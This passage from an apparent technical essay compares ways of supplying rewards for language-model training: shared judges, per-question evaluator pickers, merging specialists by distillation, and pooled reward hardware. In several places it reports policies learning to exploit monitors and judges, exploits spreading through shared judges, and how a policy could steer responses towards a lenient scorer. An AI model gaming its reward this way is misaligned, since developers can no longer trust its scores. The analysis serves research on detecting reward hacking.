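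*Steering RL Training* compares penalising the attempts that such a monitor flags with screening them out. Penalties reduced hacking more, but they also did more harm to the policy's coding ability when the monitor was inaccurate. Some policies also learned to exploit the monitor's flaws.

### Defending a judge that many developers share

Retraining is much harder when many projects share a judge that its developer rarely updates. Each policy moves away from the judge's training data in its own direction, so the judge needs fresh outputs from all of them. Each update also changes the rewards for every project in the middle of a training run. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats future-proofing as a property developers should test before relying on a judge for long. In the formula above, a team that never gets an updated judge has k = 1 and gains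 nothing from the extra term.

Sharing a judge across companies also helps exploits spread. Lyu and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning data with about 1% hacked examples was enough for the behaviour to return during reinforcement learning. Suppose one company's policy learns to exploit a judge, and another company trains on that policy's outputs. If both use the same judge, the second policy starts with a behaviour that its judge will reward, whereas under a different judge the behaviour may earn nothing and disappear. Ensembles are also less useful as an independent check if every company's ensemble includes the shared judge or models derived from it.

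Developers benefit most from sharing work that does not depend on the policy. When one developer finds a new exploit, an adversarial example based on it can protect everyone after the next update. Developers also need to measure only once per version how often a judge accepts empty answers, and Lyu and colleagues have published these rates for seven open judges. Each team then only has to sample its own policy. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, 4,000 responses were enough, about 5% of the number in a training run. They acknowledge that the published rates could also help someone game an evaluation that uses one of these judges.

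Questions with exact answers are also worth pooling, since every developer can use them to check whether true accuracy is still rising with the judge's score. Pooling preference data helps less. By Aouad and colleagues' formula, if ten developers each contributed 30,000 comparisons to a shared reward model, the possible gain would be only about 11% larger than what each could achieve alone.

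## What can be shared if a single reward model cannot?

Developers who use several evaluators instead of a single reward model can still share parts of the work between them. They can share a system that picks an evaluator for each question, or train separate specialist models and merge them into one. They can also share the recipe and data for training reward models, or only the machines that run them. These options can be combined, and NVIDIA, for example, uses several.

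### Picking a scorer for each question

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, built a system in which a language model, GPT-5 by default, chooses the evaluator. It starts with a library that contains one general reward model. For each training question, it decides whether anything in the library is suitable. If not, it adds a new tool in one of two ways:

- **Retrieval.** For chat and other work that needs judgement, it searches the model-sharing site Hugging Face for a reward model of up to about 10 billion parameters, ranks the results, downloads the best match and writes the code to run it.
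- **Programming.** For mathematics and code, it drafts up to five ways to check the answer and turns the best one into a Python program. The program might extract the final number or run the submitted code on test cases.

Feng and colleagues trained two policies on a mixture of mathematics, code, translation and chat. The table gives average scores across nine test sets.

| Source of reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
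|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.8 | 29.1 |
| Skywork scalar reward model | 23.5 | 29.3 |
| A reward chosen by people for each kind of task | 33.6 | 44.4 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 39.9 | 45.9 |
| RLAR | 41.7 | 47.2 |

Feng and colleagues report improvements of 10% and 62% over the policies before training, but RLAR's lead over the GPT-5 judge is only 1.8 and 1.3 points. More than a third of the Qwen policy's gain comes from one set of grade-school mathematics problems, where its score rose from 32.0% to 93.7%. Much of that rise probably reflects answer format, because the Qwen policies trained with scalar reward models scored zero on the same problems after learning to write answers in another dataset's format.

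An 80-step training run used 120 million GPT-5 tokens and 288 GPU hours with the GPT-5 judge, compared with 23.7 million tokens and 72 GPU hours with RLAR.

Skill-RM uses one judge, which chooses which rubrics and checking programs to consult from a library. Chen and colleagues wrote a procedure that specifies when the judge should use these resources and how it should record the evidence for each criterion. A fixed rule then computes the reward from that record. With this procedure, the average score of Qwen3.5-27B on three reward model benchmarks rose from 83.9 to 86.2. When Chen and colleagues instead pasted the resources into the prompt, the average fell to 81.0, so the benefit came from consulting them selectively.

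The gains in training were smaller. A policy trained to follow instructions with Skill-RM averaged 45.9 on three tests, compared with 44.7 for VerIF, an earlier system that used the same training data. The extra steps also make Skill-RM slower than a scalar reward model, and people still have to curate the procedure.

### Who checks the picker?

Feng and colleagues tested RLAR's picker on about 400 questions from RewardBench 2, with 50 leading reward models to choose from. The best single model was right on 87.2% of the questions. With GPT-5.1 choosing a model for each question, the picker reached 90.4%, and a perfect picker would have reached 93.5%. The picker got 13 more questions right than the best single model, about half of the possible improvement. Averaging the scores of all 50 models gave only 51.5%.

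If a picker chooses the grader for each question, a small share of wrong choices can undo the precision of an exact check. Suppose it sends 95% of mathematics questions to a perfect checker and 5% to a chat reward model that accepts 40% of wrong answers. The overall false positive rate is 0.05 × 40%, or 2%. That is 20 times the 0.1% needed for 95% of rewarded answers to be correct when a policy succeeds on only 2% of its attempts.

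The picker also relies on what developers write about their own models. Before RLAR adds a downloaded model to the library, it checks that the description it wrote matches the model's documentation, but not that the documentation is true. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that some documentation contains outdated claims and that misleading documentation could fool the system. Testing each downloaded model on questions with known answers before using it in training can reduce this risk.

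RLAR's picker uses the policy's response as well as the question to choose a scorer, so a policy could in principle learn to write responses that get sent to a lenient one. Choosing the scorer from the question alone would be safer. It would also ensure that the same evaluator scores every response in a GRPO group, which is necessary for the scores to be comparable. Agent tasks would be harder for a picker, because it would have to detect when a database check like ThinkingBox's is available.

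### Training specialists and merging them

Developers can also avoid a common reward by training a separate policy for each kind of work and then merging the policies. The Chinese company Xiaomi introduced the method that several laboratories now use, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes three stages:

1. Xiaomi fine-tuned a pretrained model on examples of many kinds of task.
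2. It trained copies of this model as specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding, search and safety, each with its own reward.
3. A student model answered prompts from all the areas, and the specialist for each prompt acted as its teacher.

In the last stage, the teacher writes nothing. It only supplies the probability that it would have given each token the student wrote, and the advantage of that token is

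advantage = log( teacher's probability / student's probability )

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the advantage is log 3, or about +1.1, and the student becomes more likely to write it. If the teacher gives it 0.05 and the student gives it 0.5, the advantage is about −2.3, and the student becomes less likely to write it. Every token gets its own feedback, which avoids the credit assignment problem of a single reward at the end. Unit test results, rubric scores and preferences don't need a common scale, because each affects only its own specialist. Xiaomi can also add an ordinary outcome reward to this advantage.

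NVIDIA used the same method for a larger set of specialists (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). The table shows some of both companies' results.

| Model and test | Student before merging | Best teacher | Student after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo: mathematics (AIME 2025) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| MiMo: software (SWE-bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| MiMo: web research (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
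| MiMo: creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
| Nemotron: command line (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 44.5 | 50.0 | 54.0 |
| Nemotron: office work (GDPval) | 28.9 | 49.5 | 46.7 |
| Nemotron: expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 25.6 | 32.1 | 26.7 |

Merging preserved most of the specialists' skill in mathematics, software and office work. It was much less effective on expert questions, where the Nemotron student closed only 17% of the gap to its teacher. According to NVIDIA, this is because the teacher, unlike the student, had been trained on solutions written by another company's model. The teacher only scores what the student writes, so it cannot pass on a line of reasoning that the student never produces. In creative writing, MiMo had no teacher better than the student, and the student's score fell.

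Teachers and students also have to be similar. NVIDIA found that it could not merge specialists effectively when their fine-tuning data differed too much from the student's. A short round of fine-tuning on the teacher's data before merging raised the final office-work score from 35.3 to 46.7. In *MOPD* (2026), replacing the mathematics teacher with a stronger model of different origin made training unstable, and one version of the method collapsed around step 18.

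Training the specialists takes the most computing, and NVIDIA had more than ten of them. Scoring responses with the teachers adds less. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes merging twelve specialists, points out that each response goes to only one teacher, so the computing needed for scoring doesn't grow with the number of teachers.

Merging still requires a good reward for each specialist. If a specialist learns to exploit its reward, the student will copy the exploit along with the skill. But a developer can test each specialist before merging and leave out any that exploit their rewards, which is harder when one policy is trained on all the rewards at once.

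### One mixed run or several separate ones

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) tests whether separate training is worthwhile. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, then trained it on mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and agent tasks. They either used one mixed run or used five separate runs and then merged the resulting models.

| Method | Average on nine benchmarks | GPU hours for reinforcement learning and merging |
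|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning | 48.0 | – |
| One mixed run | 61.2 | 10,051 |
| Five specialists, weights combined directly | 61.0 | 15,779 |
| Five specialists, merged by on-policy distillation | 61.6 | 17,230 |

The mixed run scored within half a point of distillation using 58.3% of the GPU hours. When the separate runs were shortened to 200 steps each, so that their total matched the mixed run's 1,000, the mixed run led by 4.15 points. The five areas barely interfered with one another, and the reasoning areas helped each other. However, mixed training severely weakened the model's ability to verify its own steps. The study used only verifiable rewards, so it doesn't show what happens when a mixed run includes human preferences.

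NVIDIA's experience suggests that mixing tasks in one run stops being enough when some tasks take much longer than others or when there are too many environments. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on all tasks at once was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than earlier staged training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) kept a mixed run for most verifiable tasks, but gave software engineering a separate stage because its attempts took much longer, and put RLHF last. By Ultra, NVIDIA had so many environments that each contributed only a few examples to any update. Its batches held 512 prompts, so 50 environments of equal size would get about ten each. NVIDIA still trained the student model in a mixed run, but developed specialists in parallel, some starting from that student and others from earlier versions of the model.

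A mixed run looks like the better choice for a handful of verifiable areas. Specialists make more sense when a developer has dozens of areas, or when some tasks take far longer than others.

### What a specialist judge adds

Many specialists work in areas where responses can't be checked exactly. In *E-GenRM*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a judge for one such specialist, a shopping agent on Alibaba's Taobao. They collected a month of shoppers' behaviour, grouped it into tasks that each ended in a purchase, and had a language model rewrite the records as conversations with an agent. A shopper's later choices indicated which of two responses was better. For example, if a shopper compared three products and then bought one, the better response explained the differences and leaned towards that product.

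The judge writes its own weighted rubric for each task and cites evidence for every score. During reinforcement learning, it earned a reward for choosing the right response and a smaller one for making factual claims that the evidence supported.

The 27-billion-parameter E-GenRM judge was 87.40% accurate on 373 decisions labelled by e-commerce experts. That was 6.97 points above the best baseline, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash with a rubric for the whole dataset, but the comparison is uneven because this version of E-GenRM could look up product information and reviews. Without lookups, it scored 82.57%, a lead of 2.14 points, or eight decisions. Lookups therefore contributed more to its lead over Gemini than specialised training did.

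Skywork's general reward model, which has 8 billion parameters, was also surprisingly accurate, at 76.94%, even though Sun and colleagues did not train it on their shopping data. A 27-billion-parameter scalar reward model that they trained on the shopping preferences reached only 66.22%.

When Sun and colleagues used E-GenRM to train the shopping agent with GRPO, its overall score in offline tests rose from 0.653 to 0.728. Training with a Gemini judge calibrated by experts instead raised the score to 0.715, which is more than 80% of that gain. In a 14-day test with real Taobao users, an agent trained with E-GenRM improved the rate of effective shopping assistance by 1.39 percentage points and user satisfaction by 2.33 points. Gains of this size could easily justify a specialist judge for a shop as large as Taobao, but a smaller company might do nearly as well with a general judge and good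 product data.

### Sharing the recipe

RewardBench 2 (Malik et al.) advises developers to reuse the recipe of a good reward model and retrain it for their own policy, because reward models from a different lineage than the policy gave poor training results. Developers still save the work of finding good data and settings, but they have to train and test a new reward model for each policy.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that larger policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially when that model was smaller or less capable than the policy. NVIDIA therefore trained a new judge for Ultra's chat specialist from Ultra's own fine-tuned model, reusing the method it had developed for Nemotron 3 Super. The judge compares two responses and can follow principles supplied in its prompt, so the chat team could correct a weakness in the policy by changing the principles without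 retraining the judge.

NVIDIA then reused the judge's weights. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), which describes a model meant to run on local hardware, states that the model's RLHF used the Ultra judge. Reusing a judge for a smaller policy is probably safer than reusing it for a larger one, because a judge built for a company's strongest policy is less likely to be outmatched by a smaller one. Both policies come from the same company, so Bolt does not show that the judge would suit an unrelated model.

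Data can transfer between model families more easily than a reward model can. *To Mix or To Merge* trained its Qwen model on data that NVIDIA had released with Nemotron 3 Nano, in similar proportions, and matched Alibaba's own version of the model. That data came with verifiable rewards, so its labels did not depend on which policy produced the answers. Preference data may transfer less well, since people can only compare the responses they are shown.

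Once a developer has a recipe, retraining a reward model can take little data. Sun and colleagues used fewer than 7,000 examples in E-GenRM's three training stages.

### Sharing the machines

Evaluators can share hardware even if they have nothing else in common. *DistRS* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a pooled reward service from Peking University and ByteDance. Pooling is useful because exact checks can take a lot of computing time. To score a program written for a GPU, the service first compiles it on CPUs, which takes tens of seconds. It then runs the program for several more seconds on a GPU with no other jobs, so that the speed measurement is fair. In production, such checks can occupy thousands of CPUs and hundreds of GPUs.

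Much of this hardware would normally sit idle. In a training run that Zhu and colleagues analysed, no requests arrived for about half of each step, because the policy was still writing its first programs or the trainer was updating the policy's weights. Demand also grew during training, because more of the policy's programs compiled and therefore had to be run.

DistRS saves hardware by delaying checks that are not urgent. The trainer cannot update the policy until it has every score in the batch, so an early score brings no benefit. Suppose seven programs arrive in the first minute and an eighth after five minutes, and each takes 30 seconds to check. Checking the first seven immediately could require seven GPUs. A single GPU can check them one after another in three and a half minutes and be free before the eighth arrives, so the update is not delayed.

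The service uses earlier batches to predict when checks will arrive and how long they will take, then adds or removes machines to match. It gives priority to the training runs whose batches are due to finish soonest. If a check takes much longer than predicted, the service adjusts the number of machines. In tests on real training runs, DistRS reduced the reward service's GPU use by a factor of up to 3.79 and its CPU use by a factor of up to 2.16, with little delay to training. These figures are best cases and exclude the hardware that trains the policy.

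Pooling hardware also weakens the cost argument for a single reward model, because separate evaluators cost less to run when they share the same machines.

### What laboratories reported in 2026

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the clearest change of approach. DeepSeek entirely replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage used for its previous model with distillation from more than ten specialist models. It also stopped using scalar reward models. Rules and tests score the tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, the policy judges responses against rubrics and is trained to judge as well as to answer, much as in URPO. The judge therefore changes whenever the policy does, which is almost the opposite of using one fixed judge for many policies.

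| Report | How the developers combined rewards | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | Programs and a judge for checkable answers, tests for code agents, a judge with rubrics for helpfulness and safety | Merging specialists |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | One mixed run on verifiable tasks, then software engineering, then RLHF | Mixing verifiable rewards, with preferences kept separate |
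| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | A mixed run for the student, plus specialists with tests, programs or judges | Merging specialists and reusing a recipe |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Rules and tests, with the policy as judge elsewhere | Merging specialists |
| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* | Twelve specialists, with one teacher per prompt | Merging specialists |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* | RLHF with Ultra's judge, then training in agent environments | Sharing one judge between related policies |
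| *Micius-Flash* (2026) | Four specialists, with one teacher per type of task | Merging specialists |

Other developers have also adopted the method. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) places Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 in the same group, and Lambert lists the latest GPT models among its users, though without a source. Adoption is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, since laboratories copy one another and mostly report the pipeline they settled on. *To Mix or To Merge* compared the approaches and found almost no difference in quality, but it covered only five areas and a 4-billion-parameter model.

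Xiaomi, DeepSeek and NVIDIA all use programs or tests for much of their checkable work and learned judges for open-ended work. Bolt is the only model in the table whose developers report reusing another model's trained judge, and they used it only for RLHF.
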